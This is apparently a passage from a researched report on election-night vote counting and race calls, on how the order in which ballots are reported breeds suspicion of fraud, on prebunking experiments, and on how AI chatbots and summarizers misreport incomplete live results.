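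AP now cites 2000 as an example of its caution because it never called the presidency for Bush. That refusal was correct and took some nerve, since all the major networks had already made the call. But AP had joined the earlier call for Gore, so its record that night was better than the networks', though not perfect.

Afterwards, the networks promised not to call a state until all its polls had closed. Voter News Service shut down in 2003, after its new computer system failed during the 2002 midterms. The networks and AP replaced it with the National Election Pool and hired Edison Research to run the exit polls. Even with these changes, analysts had to estimate the outstanding vote.

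### Arizona, 2020

Fox News called Arizona for Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern on election night in 2020, and AP did the same at 2:51 a.m. The other major networks waited more than a week. The two early calls were not fully independent, because Fox and AP had both used VoteCast, a large voter survey that AP developed with partners including Fox. The other networks used Edison's exit polls.

When AP made its call, Biden led by about 130,000 votes with roughly 80% of the expected vote counted. This implies that about 650,000 ballots were outstanding and that Trump needed 60% of them. Many were mail ballots from Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and mail ballots counted earlier had favoured Biden.

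But voters who returned their mail ballots at the last minute were much more Republican than those who returned them early. Biden's lead shrank for days and ended at 10,457 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. Ballot type had been a poor guide because it put both groups in the same category.

Both calls named the right winner, and Fox and AP could argue that they had expected Trump to gain and had correctly judged that he would fall short. But it is hard to say that a candidate who made up more than nine tenths of the deficit had no path to victory. A race caller who acts at 90% certainty will usually be right, so one correct result can't show that the evidence met AP's standard at 2:51 a.m.

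The disagreement also affected the national totals. For several days, AP and Fox credited Biden with 264 electoral votes while other networks, which had not called Arizona and its 11 votes, had 253. An AI summarizer that started with AP's 264 and then added Arizona when another network called it would have counted the state twice.

Fox stood by its call despite furious complaints from the Trump campaign and many of its own viewers. In January 2021, it parted with Chris Stirewalt, the politics editor who had defended the call on air. Arnon Mishkin, who ran the decision desk, stayed. AP also kept its call, and its published rule is still to call a race only when the trailing candidates have no path to victory.

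## How early leads feed suspicion, and whether explanation helps

By the time a news organisation calls a close race, many people have spent hours or days seeing the losing candidate in first place. That impression can persist through what psychologists call cumulative redundancy bias, in which people judge a competitor more favourably for having led in earlier running totals, even when they know the final total.

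The earlier totals are redundant because the final one already contains them. In the invented election, suppose officials publish ten updates of 100,000 ballots each, with the Election Day votes first. A ballot in the first update counts toward all ten totals a viewer sees, but a ballot in the last counts toward only one. The Republican leads in eight of the ten updates. Averaging all ten percentages would give the Republican 53.6%, six points above the final 47.6%. Viewers don't calculate this average, but it shows how far their overall impression can drift from the result if they don't discard the old totals.

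### Peter, Robert and the school election

In *Stop the Count!*, Vaz, Ingendahl and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias could make an honest election look stolen. They ran seven online experiments in summer 2024, each with about 200 British and American participants, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Why We Are Taken in by the Accusation of Election Fraud*.

*A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes* (Petrova, 2025) describes Study 1, which used a school election between "Peter" and "Robert". Peter always won by the same margin, but some participants saw him lead from the start, while others saw him trail until the last ballots. Those who saw him lead early liked him better and expected him to be more successful in future. Those who saw him trail rated Robert as the better candidate, even though Robert had lost.

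In Study 2, participants watched the same kind of count and then read about rumours of rigging. They thought manipulation and a wrong winner were both more likely if Peter had come from behind. Study 3 gave the totals as percentages, as news sites usually do, and the result was the same.

### Georgia's count, forwards and backwards

In Study 4, the researchers replaced the invented votes with Georgia's count from the 2020 U.S. presidential election. Clearer Thinking's *Report #14* (2025), an independent replication, describes the design. The 195 participants thought the election was in Eastern Europe. They saw ten running totals, each adding roughly a tenth of the vote, and the final totals were the same for everyone. One group saw the votes added in the order Georgia had reported them, so the winner trailed until the tenth total. The other group saw roughly what the totals would have been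 if the precincts had reported in reverse, and the winner led in all ten.

Everyone then read about rumours of a rigged count and a wrong winner, which the people responsible for the count denied. Participants rated the likelihood of each rumour from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was among people who saw the late lead.

| Question | Original study (195 people) | Replication (364 people) |
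|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that someone manipulated the count? | +1.04 points | +1.14 points |
| How likely is it that the wrong candidate won? | +1.31 points | +1.41 points |

The test statistics imply a gap of about half a standard deviation on the manipulation question. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen the late lead would be more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the order made no difference. The effect is real, but many people who saw a reversal were unconcerned.

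The averages don't show whether a few people became very suspicious or many became slightly so. In the original data, the late-lead group seemed to split into doubters and believers, while in the replication most answers clustered around the middle of the scale. Clearer Thinking can't explain the difference, which matters in practice because suspicion is much easier to address in people who are unsure than in people who are convinced.

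Garro and Ortega (2026), in *A comment on “Stop the Count!”*, checked the calculations for all seven studies using the original data. They reproduced the results, except for a minor discrepancy in Study 5 that didn't affect its conclusion. Together with the replication, this makes it very unlikely that the basic finding is a fluke or a coding error.

It is less clear how far the finding carries over to a real election night. Participants knew nothing about the country, its parties or its election officials, so they had little to judge by except the order of the totals and their beliefs about Eastern Europe. The researchers also gave both groups a rumour of cheating to read. Because both groups read it, the rumour can't account for the gap between them, but the gap might be smaller without it. Participants also only rated likelihoods and didn't have to decide whether to share a post, join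 a protest or refuse to accept a result.

Georgia's result was also extremely close. The replication asked people to explain their ratings, and ChatGPT sorted the answers from the early-lead group. About 37% mentioned the narrow margin, and about 7% mentioned that different regions might report at different times, though Clearer Thinking warns that this sorting is only a rough guide. A late reversal that ends in a five-point win might look less suspicious than one that ends in a near tie.

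### Suspicion before the end, and across parties

People can suspect manipulation before the final result is known. In Study 5, the Georgia count stopped just before the end, when one candidate had only just overtaken the other, and participants thought manipulation in favour of the new leader was more likely. When the order was reversed, however, participants suspected manipulation in favour of the candidate whose early lead was shrinking, according to Petrova. That candidate was still ahead, so some people may suspect whoever is leading when they are asked. If a lasting impression of the early leader's strength had driven their suspicion, they would have suspected manipulation in favour of the candidate who was catching up.

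Study 7 stopped disguising the election and showed American Democrats and Republicans a count labelled as Biden against Trump in 2020. Party loyalty had a strong effect, with each side more inclined to suspect fraud by the other. But members of both parties were more suspicious of fraud in Biden's favour when they saw him take the lead late than when he led throughout. This is the best answer to the objection that Study 4 used an unfamiliar election, although by 2024 most Americans presumably had a settled opinion about 2020.

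### A lasting impression or a mistaken assumption?

"Bias" may be too harsh a word for some of this suspicion. Nobody had told the participants in Study 4 how officials ordered the count. Anyone who assumes a random order, as Texas's expert did in 2020, has good reason to be astonished when the lead changes after 90% of the vote has been counted. If that assumption alone causes the suspicion, telling people about the order should remove it.

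Study 1 suggests that there is also another cause. People still preferred the early leader even though nobody had mentioned cheating and the final totals were on the screen. Vaz, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *Unconscious Cognitive Processes May Fuel Election Fraud Beliefs*, calls this "cold cognition", meaning that people can form a wrong belief just by processing information, without any wish to believe it. If that is right, an explanation should help less, because people can know why the order was misleading and still keep the impression it gave them.

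Surprise probably plays a part too. *Suspicious Minds*, an analysis of American presidential elections, compares voters' ratings of the accuracy of the 2020 count before and after the election. Losing voters who had not expected to lose lowered their rating by more than those who had. Independents and even Biden voters who had not predicted his victory also lowered theirs, by a little over half as much. An early lead gives people a new expectation that later results can disappoint, so surprise and cumulative redundancy bias are hard to separate on a real election night.

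### What an explanation changes

Study 6 tested whether an explanation helps. All the participants saw the late lead, and some were also given the kind of reason officials gave in 2020, that cities and rural counties report at different times. The explanation lowered suspicion but did not remove it. This result is roughly consistent with some people having assumed a random order and others having a lingering impression of the early leader. It is also consistent with some people not believing the explanation, or distrusting all elections. In the replication of Study 4, about a quarter of the people who had seen a steady lead cited a general distrust of elections as a reason for their answers.

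A much larger experiment appears more encouraging. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024), in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, surveyed nearly 10,000 Americans in spring 2023. Prebunking means warning people about a misleading pattern or claim before they meet it. Here, half the participants watched a 40-second video from Arizona's Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, with the message that "accurate election results take time". All participants then read that the Democrat had won Arizona's 2022 race for governor, and half also learned that news organisations had taken six days to call the race. The table shows how many said they trusted Arizona's election results "some" or "a lot".

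| | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% | −6.5 points |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% | −5.0 points |
| Effect of the video | +2.4 points | +3.9 points | |

Learning about a six-day wait lowered trust by 6.5 points from 66.7%, though nobody had mentioned fraud. The video recovered 3.9 of those points, bringing trust to 64.1%. Lockhart and colleagues write in their abstract that the video "more than makes up for" the loss, but the description in the body of their paper, "mostly ameliorated", fits the figures better.

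The word "inoculates" in the title is also too strong, because it implies that people who watched the video would lose much less trust on hearing of the delay. Viewers lost 5 points and everyone else lost 6.5, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The video mainly raised trust by a few points, whether or not people knew about the delay. That gain is still worthwhile, especially since the video raised trust by 7.5 points among Republicans, whose trust the delay had hurt most.

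### Information about security, with and without a warning

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested a different kind of explanation, called prebunking, which described the safeguards that protect elections, such as the checks on votes and machines. It used material from the US government's cybersecurity agency and Brazil's electoral court. In the first two trials, it opened with a warning that people might try to mislead the reader with false claims. A comparison group read statements by allies of Trump or Bolsonaro accepting that their side had lost, and a control group read something unrelated.

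The American trial ran just before the 2022 midterms. The share of people who said Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020 was 71.8% in the control group, 75.4% after prebunking and 76.1% after statements from Republicans. The statements had a clearer advantage among Republican participants, where the shares were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%. But most effects of the statements were no longer detectable in the follow-up surveys in December and January, whereas prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. The Brazilian trial took place after Bolsonaro's defeat and the storming of Congress, and confidence in the 2022 election rose from 56.6% to 63.4% with prebunking.

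The third trial, in the United States in January 2023, left out the forewarning for some participants. Prebunking without the warning improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while prebunking with it produced no statistically significant improvement on any of them. When Carey and colleagues compared the two versions directly, they found a clear difference on only one of the six measures. It is therefore safer to conclude that the facts produce the benefit and the warning adds little than that the warning backfires. The warning may put off Republicans in particular, since they believed slightly more false claims when it was included.

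Whether prebunking helped in this trial depends on the outcome measured. The share of people with confidence in the 2022 election was 86.8% in both the control group and the group that received prebunking without the warning. But the share who believed false statements about election procedures was 19.5% in the control group and 10.6% in the prebunking group, and among Republicans it fell by more than half.

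Fact-checking a single claim has an even narrower effect. In December 2022, members of the same survey panel read an article debunking Republican claims about ballot-printing problems in Maricopa County, Arizona. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues found that readers became less likely to believe that only conservative areas had been affected, and slightly less likely to think the winner illegitimate, but their general confidence in American elections didn't change. So accurately explaining why a lead disappeared in one county may settle doubts about that county without increasing trust in the next one.

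### Why the trials seem to disagree

In both experiments, an explanation helped but didn't fully solve the problem. The results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Vaz and colleagues emphasise the suspicion that remained, while Lockhart and colleagues emphasise the trust that came back.

| Experiment | When the explanation came | What it explained | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
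| Vaz and colleagues, Study 6 | With a count in which the lead changed late | Why the lead changed | Suspicion about that count | Lower, but still present |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Before participants learned of a delay | Why counting takes time | Trust in Arizona's results | Up by 2 to 4 points |
| Carey and colleagues, United States, 2022 | Before the midterms | Security measures, with a warning | Belief that Biden won in 2020, among others | Up by about 4 points |
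| Carey and colleagues, United States, 2023 | After the midterms | Security measures, with or without a warning | Confidence and factual beliefs | Large gains in factual beliefs, small ones in confidence |
| Carey, Chun and colleagues | After a disputed result | Why one fraud claim was false | That claim and general confidence | Only beliefs about that election improved |

The most important difference between the studies is probably what participants had to explain away. Those in Study 6 had watched a candidate lead for almost the entire count and then lose. Those in the Arizona experiment read one sentence about a delay and saw no running totals, so they had no early leader to remember. Someone could accept that careful counting takes six days and still find it odd that the votes counted on day five favoured one side.

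Timing may also matter, but these experiments can't show how much. The Arizona video came first, which fits the theory that people absorb a correction better before they form a wrong impression. But it also differed from the explanation in Study 6 in length, format and subject. It came from a real election office, whereas participants in Study 6 were judging officials they knew nothing about. The samples also differed in size, and a gain of 2.4 points that is clear among 10,000 people would be undetectable among 200.

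An experiment could settle this by showing every participant a count, varying both the order of the ballots and whether the explanation comes before the first total or after the reversal, and including a group that sees a steady lead with no explanation. None of these studies did all of that, so the advice to explain the order before the lead changes is a sensible but untested inference from related evidence.

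AI can at least help write such explanations. A team led by Caltech researchers built a system that drafts prebunking articles about election rumours, according to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*. Among the voters tested, the articles reduced the damage rumours did to confidence. The benefit was still measurable a week later and held across parties.

Getting people to read an explanation is harder. Experts who spoke to Scientific American praised the trials by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues but doubted that one message could compete with a steady supply of false claims from television, radio and politicians. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content* that most Trump supporters came across little online content of any kind about election fraud, including corrections, around the 2020 and 2022 elections.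 This may be the strongest reason to put an explanation inside the answer to "Who is winning?", where people who would never look for an article about ballot processing will see it.

The alternative is to change what people see. The Bochum researchers suggest announcing results only when the count is complete, although they accept that silence might also cause suspicion. The Arizona experiment partly supports that worry, since a delay alone reduced trust. Vaz's other suggestion, counting mail ballots earlier, seems better because it makes a late reversal less likely without making anyone wait. As Vaz says, it would remove the pattern that triggers people's bias without changing the bias itself.

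### Bolivia, 2019

Suspicion of late votes helped bring down Bolivia's government after the presidential election of October 20, 2019. To avoid a runoff, President Evo Morales, who was seeking a fourth term, needed either a majority or at least 40% of the vote and a ten-point lead over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa.

At 7:50 p.m., with about 83% of voting booths counted, Morales led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then stopped publishing updates for nearly 24 hours. His lead was 10.15 points when updates resumed and 10.57 in the final count. If the booths were of similar size, Morales needed to win the remaining votes by about 20 points and won them by about 24.

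The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent observers, expressed surprise the next day at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend". Its audit later described "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count". On November 10, the OAS published preliminary findings that raised several concerns, including the late shift. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Within hours, the heads of the military and police asked him to resign, and he left for Mexico, saying he had been the victim of a coup.

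Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, argue that Bolivia's procedures would produce a late shift towards Morales even in an honest election. A handful of randomly chosen voters count the votes at their own booth, so booths with less educated voters tend to have less educated counters. These booths leaned towards Morales and sent in their results later. Staff at a central office then checked photographs of the tally sheets, choosing at random from those that had arrived. Checking stopped overnight while new sheets kept coming in, and drawing at random from the large backlog the next day changed the trend abruptly. This doesn't explain the jump that the OAS reported at 95%, which the researchers conclude was created by errors in method and coding.

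Irfan Nooruddin, the political scientist who had analysed the returns for the OAS, had already defended the finding in *Yes, Bolivia’s 2019 election was problematic. Here’s why* (Good Authority, 2020). He accepted that rural strongholds might report late but argued that this should produce a gradual change, whereas the data had a sudden jump. In the last 5% of the count, Morales gained 167,000 votes and Mesa only 50,000, and Morales did better than before in every department (region) with many late booths. When the critics' draft appeared in the *New York Times*, Nooruddin replied, "All my results hold", and said they disagreed because they had misunderstood the method. Rodríguez's *Response to Irfan Nooruddin’s “Comment on the 2019 Bolivia Presidential Election”* (2020) continued the exchange that August.

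Nooruddin's comparison within departments is weaker than it looks, because a department can contain both a city that reports early and remote villages that report late. The sudden step would be harder to explain if it were real, but the critics argue more convincingly that it was not. They identified specific errors, and the journal's analyst reproduced their results before publication.

Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, treated the interruption of the count as a natural experiment. They compared votes recorded before and after it with results from a 2016 referendum, and found statistically significant fraud in Morales's favour. This kind of comparison works only if the two sets of booths would otherwise have followed parallel trends. In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, a 2024 reply to a later article that used the same approach,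 Idrobo and colleagues object that the trends were already converging before the interruption. They argue that the pattern of the count can be explained without fraud, but have never claimed to prove that the election was clean. The audit's other concerns need separate evidence.

Bolivia also shows that a late shift can cause outrage without changing the leader. Morales led throughout, but his lead crossed a ten-point threshold. Idrobo and colleagues use the term "early-count mirage" for the convenient belief that, without fraud, an early advantage would last. Honest counts can even change direction. In Peru's 2021 runoff, the count moved left for most of the way and then right in the last 3%, because votes from abroad arrive by diplomatic pouch.

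### "Stop the count" and the "dumps" of 2026

Trump wrote "STOP THE COUNT" on Twitter in November 2020, as Biden was overtaking him. The Georgia experiments suggest that the order of the count made the accusation easier to believe, but not that it was the main cause of the distrust. Everyone could see the same totals, yet confidence in the national vote count rose from 61% to 88% among Trump's opponents after the election and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters, according to research that Carey, Fogarty and colleagues cite. An order effect that works on both parties can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Most of the change must come from whether people's candidate won and what that candidate told them.

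The accusation was false. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) reports on audits from 856 jurisdictions in 27 states. The errors averaged a few thousandths of a percent and did not systematically favour either candidate.

In 2026, Trump instead complained about the start of the count. In a November 9 post quoted in *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results* (Schneid, 2026), he wrote that some early voting "dumps" were "so large that it was impossible to win". He also asked how the polls could have been so wrong and blamed voting machines without offering evidence. Six days earlier, he had seemed to accept the results as they came in.

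Large early batches are a normal result of processing mail ballots in advance. Reporting those votes sooner may reduce the suspicion that Vaz and colleagues measured, but anyone who wants to allege fraud can then point to the early batch instead.

This time, few Republicans seem to have joined in. Klawans (2026), in *The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, reports that most were not questioning the results, and quotes the news agency AFP's judgement that claims of fraud had "slowed to a trickle". Even some allies who had backed Trump's claims in 2020 accepted the Democratic wins. This is press reporting about politicians and activists, published two days after Trump's post, so it is weak evidence of what Republican voters believed.

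A Trump adviser told CNN that the Democratic victory was "essentially too big to rig". David Becker, who heads the Center for Election Innovation and Research, doubted that the margin makes much difference to people who profit from election conspiracies. The order of the count may also have limited suspicion. Democrats were beating expectations from early in the evening, so fewer people spent hours expecting a Republican victory. Because the large margin and the strong early results came on the same night, nobody can tell from 2026 alone which of them kept suspicion down.

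## How AI summarizers fail on incomplete live data

An AI summarizer can mislead people about an honest count by naming a winner too soon (a false call), giving a total that officials have since updated (a stale total), or explaining the figures with something that never happened (an invented cause). Most of the known cases come from journalists who tried a handful of questions and published the bad answers, so they show that these errors happen but not how often.

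### Winners named too soon

On the evening of November 5, 2024, the news site TechCrunch asked chatbots who had won several closely watched states in that day's presidential election. Grok named Donald Trump as the winner of Ohio and North Carolina while officials in both states were still counting. According to Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation*, a second-hand account of the test, Grok cited "web searches and social media posts" as the basis for its Ohio answer. Grok also advised users to check authoritative sources such as Vote.gov, which is a voter registration site and doesn't publish results.

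Trump went on to win both states. Grok's answers were still wrong when it gave them, because they presented a likely result as settled. Inside Telecom suggests they may have come from social media posts and old election data. Trump had also won both states in 2016 and 2020, so a page from either year would have named him even if Kamala Harris had been winning.

A system that guesses can look reliable for a long time. In the 2020 presidential election, a system that predicted that the leader four hours after each state's polls closed would win would have been right in 88% of the contests.

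Apple's software made a similar mistake in January 2025, the BBC reported. It condensed BBC notifications into an alert that Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts Championship, hours before the final began. Littler had only won his semi-final, though he later won the final too. Grok may have found the wrong pages, but Apple's software had a correct, current source and left out which round he had won.

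ChatGPT gave results for elections that hadn't taken place. Before the British general election of July 2024, it reported that Labour had won 467 seats and the Conservatives 101, according to Tech.co's *ChatGPT Shirks Election Questions After Inaccurate Answers*. Labour did win, with 411 seats to the Conservatives' 121. ChatGPT also named Joe Biden as the winner of that year's US presidential election, from which he later withdrew. A test that scored only the winner's name would mark the British answer right and the American one wrong, although in both cases ChatGPT reported a result before the vote.

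### Totals that are out of date

Stale totals are harder to document than premature calls. A screenshot is enough to show that a chatbot named a winner before the count ended. To prove that a total was out of date, a tester also needs the official figure from the same minute, and the county may have updated its page before anyone checks. No well-documented case from an election night seems to have been published, but that may only be because nobody saved both the chatbot's answer and the official figure.

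A stale figure can also produce a lead that never existed. In the invented election, the Democrat has 296,500 votes when officials have counted 650,000 ballots, and the Republican has 406,000 when they have counted 800,000. If a chatbot took the Democrat's total from an article written at the earlier point and the Republican's from one written at the later point, it would report a Republican lead of 109,500 votes. The real lead never exceeds 72,000, and it is 12,000 when the later article is written. Both totals were correct when they appeared, so checking each against its own source would not reveal the error.

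### Explanations for things that didn't happen

A partial count can lead a summarizer to write an interim narrative, a story about who is winning and why. With 60% of the vote counted in the invented election, it might write that the Republican's message on prices had won over the suburbs. But the Republican leads at that point because officials counted the Election Day ballots first. Summarizers probably more often misuse a true fact, such as by citing a late campaign visit as the reason for a lead that the counting order created.

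In November 2025, Grok falsely told a user on X that Trump had won the 2020 election. Claridge (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won*, reports that Grok cited unexplained vote spikes among its evidence. Vote totals jump when a county adds a large batch of mail ballots. The count had been complete for five years, so the error can't be blamed on missing data.

Chatbots can also repeat a false explanation that someone else invented. On November 4 and 5, 2024, Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* tested them on five false claims, including one that a high return rate for absentee ballots in Detroit was evidence of fraud. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, debunked all five, and ChatGPT did less well. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had already identified the claims, so a chatbot with search could find an existing debunking. It would find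 less information about a rumour that started twenty minutes ago.

### The election nights of 2026

By early December 2026, researchers appeared to have published no test of what chatbots told people during the vote count in either Brazil's October election or the American midterms. They had watched chatbots closely before both votes, but they were studying other questions.

Brazil's electoral court had banned AI tools from recommending candidates, so ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, monitored seven chatbots during the campaign to check whether they ranked candidates, used good sources or made things up. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots mostly got the facts of the election right but cast doubt on the voting machines. Those doubts could matter on a night when the lead changes, but nobody seems to have checked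 whether they did.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on an American study of 151,872 answers from seven products across 63 races, which found large differences in accuracy between products and gaps between answers in English and Spanish. McQue also found chatbots giving wrong facts about voting. The right answer to "When is the registration deadline?" stays the same for months. A system could answer it correctly and still mishandle a vote total, or the reverse, so these studies can't replace a test on election night.

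Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* came closest, because it put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day, collecting 274,931 answers by November 1. The questions asked which candidate best fitted a voter's priorities, and at least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate 42% of the time. In Alaska's Senate race, the chatbots' picks favored Dan Sullivan by 12 points while polls had Mary Peltola ahead by 1.2. Peltola won, but the picks weren't a failed forecast, because the project hadn't asked the chatbots who would win. To test them on election night, it could have asked several times an hour who was leading and saved the official count each time.

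The site also publishes an AI-written finding each day, and the one for November 1 conflicts with a chart further down the same page. According to the finding, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins led Alaska's race for governor in polls, betting markets and chatbot forecasts, with 48% in the polls to 28.3% for the Republican Bernadette Wilson. The chart showed Wilson ahead by 2.4 points in the polls. The finding and the chart may use different polls, or the chart may combine the support for the three Republicans in the race.

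If the chart does combine the Republicans, the conflict matters, because under Alaska's ranked-choice rules a candidate can lead on first choices and still lose. According to the page, one AI model wrote the finding and another checked it. A second model can confirm that the prose matches the numbers it receives, but it can't catch a conflict with a chart that neither model was given.

### 12,600 answers about the day's news

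The best large test of chatbots on recent events used ordinary news. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected articles from six regional BBC services over 14 days in February 2026. They used these to generate 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search switched on, usually within a day of publication. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation.

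The six chatbots gave 12,600 answers in all, and 88.1% were correct. Gemini 3 Flash did best (95.6%), followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. These are good results, since in 2022 the best systems with search got about 60% on an easier test of recent news.

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually give it five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. BBC articles are also easier to find than a county clerk's results page. Newer models have overtaken all six chatbots, so the percentages are less useful than the pattern of errors.

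The chatbots' main problem was finding the right page. Of the 1,497 errors, 39% came from failing to find relevant material and 33% from finding a different source on the same subject. For example, an article in Hindi gave the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but the chatbots found English pages that put it at 10% to 12%. The chatbots sometimes reported figures of the wrong scope, such as crude oil imports in place of all imports. A chatbot could make the same mistake with election results by giving a county's total as the state's.

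Once a chatbot had the right page, it rarely misread it; only 49 of the 12,600 answers were reading errors. Better search would fix many wrong answers about the news but do little about reporting-order bias. A chatbot that finds the official results page at 9 p.m. and copies the totals correctly can still leave the reader expecting the wrong winner.

Two kinds of error that matter a lot on election night were rare in this study. Chatbots confused dates or gave outdated information in 27 cases, and dropped or misapplied an important qualifier, for example using "proposed" instead of "enacted", in 23. These low counts are not very reassuring for election night, when a vote total might change four times in an hour and "leads" is easy to confuse with "has won". Each question in the study had one correct answer, taken from one article, so a figure had little chance to go out of date between the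 article and the question. Suzgun and colleagues also suspect that they undercounted confusion about dates, because it often occurred within errors that they classified as using a different source.

In another 123 cases, the chatbot found evidence and then overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This could be one source of invented causes. A model trained on many articles about late mail ballots favoring Democrats might describe a blue shift in Ohio even if the latest totals moved the other way. This type of error made up 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's mistakes, against 6% to 10% for the other systems, although Gemini 3 Pro was one of the more accurate systems overall.

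How often a chatbot cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth of the six systems for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and ranked third. Six systems are too few to establish a general relationship, but a link to a results page doesn't show that the chatbot used the latest version or that the page covers the right race.

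Chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi (79%) than in the other five languages (about 90%), partly because they relied on English-language sources when answering in Hindi. Someone using a chatbot to follow the count in a Bihar state election may get worse answers than these averages suggest, because much of the detailed coverage is in Hindi.

The researchers also switched off web search for the North American questions. Accuracy dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points, but the chatbots still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. They often knew enough about a story to guess what had happened next, so a correct answer about today's news is weak evidence that the chatbot has seen it.

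### When the question contains the error

Someone who sees a 12-point Republican lead at 9 p.m. may ask, "Why did the Democrat lose?" The question wrongly assumes that the Democrat lost, and a chatbot that accepts this has to invent a cause. Suzgun and colleagues tested a similar problem by adding a small factual error, such as a wrong name or an altered timeline, to each of 100 questions about North American news. They also gave each question a sixth answer option, "Insufficient information to answer".

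One article described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked about the makeup of the group of six survivors. One option repeated the description of the dead almost word for word. A chatbot that matched phrases without checking whom they described would choose that option.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions answered correctly | False premise noticed | Altered questions answered correctly |
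|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

(The ordinary questions cover all six languages, so the first column isn't an exact baseline for the other two.)

Claude noticed the error in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so it must have noticed the error and still answered wrongly in at least 32 cases. Grok answered at least 11 questions correctly without pointing out the error. Noticing a problem and acting on it are evidently separate skills, and noticing helps the user only if the final answer includes the warning.

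The scores may understate how well the chatbots would do in conversation. One altered question wrongly credited another organisation's figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation. A chatbot that chose 53% gave the right number but did not correct the source, which it might have done in a free-form answer. An AI model also wrote the errors as deliberate traps, and real users make different mistakes. Even so, GPT-5's drop to 19% is probably too large for the scoring alone to explain, especially since GPT-5 detected so few of the errors.

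A false premise about an unfinished count could be harder to reject than one about an avalanche. An article can directly contradict the claim that six people survived the avalanche, but at 9 p.m. the only evidence against the claim that the Democrat has lost is that the race hasn't been called and more ballots are still to come. The study didn't include a question of this kind.

### Summaries that later reports overturn

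Live blogs and alerts need summaries that stay accurate as reports arrive. Zou, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) built the StreamSum benchmark for this problem in *Detect, Remask, Repair*. Each example has an early set of reports, a full set and a reference summary based on the full set. In one example, early reports on battery fires in Australia give 1,800 incidents and three deaths, and later reports give 2,140 incidents and eight deaths.

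The timelines are synthetic. AI agents started from real news articles, planned how the facts would change and wrote a series of updates. Other agents removed unrealistic or repetitive examples. The changes include revised numbers, new locations, corrected attributions and complete reversals of the outcome. The subjects range from politics to disasters.

StreamSum includes only examples in which the early reports gave weak support to the final summary and the full reports gave strong support. This guarantees that the updates matter, but it also means that StreamSum can't be used to estimate how often early summaries turn out to be wrong.

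Writing a new summary from all the reports produced the most accurate results on StreamSum, though the paper mainly presents a faster method that repairs only the outdated words. Running the system again can therefore often fix a stale summary, but someone has to do so and replace the copies already in circulation, such as an alert that may stay on a locked phone for hours.

Updating a summary doesn't help in the same way when the latest data are unrepresentative. In the battery example, the early summary becomes wrong when a new report contradicts it. In the invented election, the latest total at 60% is complete and correct for its time, so a fresh summary would repeat the 12-point Republican lead. Correcting that impression would require information about ballots that no report has yet covered.

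### When old news outnumbers new

An AI summarizer may be given the latest report and still use an earlier one. In *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) created StreamBench to test this with 15,354 real articles about 605 events from six large stories, including two US presidential elections, the California wildfires and the 2016 Olympics. The researchers tested seven language models, with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on sorting articles by topic, answering questions and writing summaries.

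The models received articles from a seven-day window that moved forward one day at a time, so outdated articles about a fire could outnumber the one with the latest injury figure. An article about a different fire nearby could also contain a similar number. To answer correctly, a model had to choose the right fire and then the most recent report about it.

Vote counts have both problems. A big early lead might generate forty articles by midnight, while only two report that it has disappeared. A summarizer that weights claims by how often they appear would tend to report whichever candidate led longest as the leader, much like the viewers with cumulative redundancy bias. A search for "Michigan results" might also return the Senate race, the governor's race and the same contests from two years earlier.

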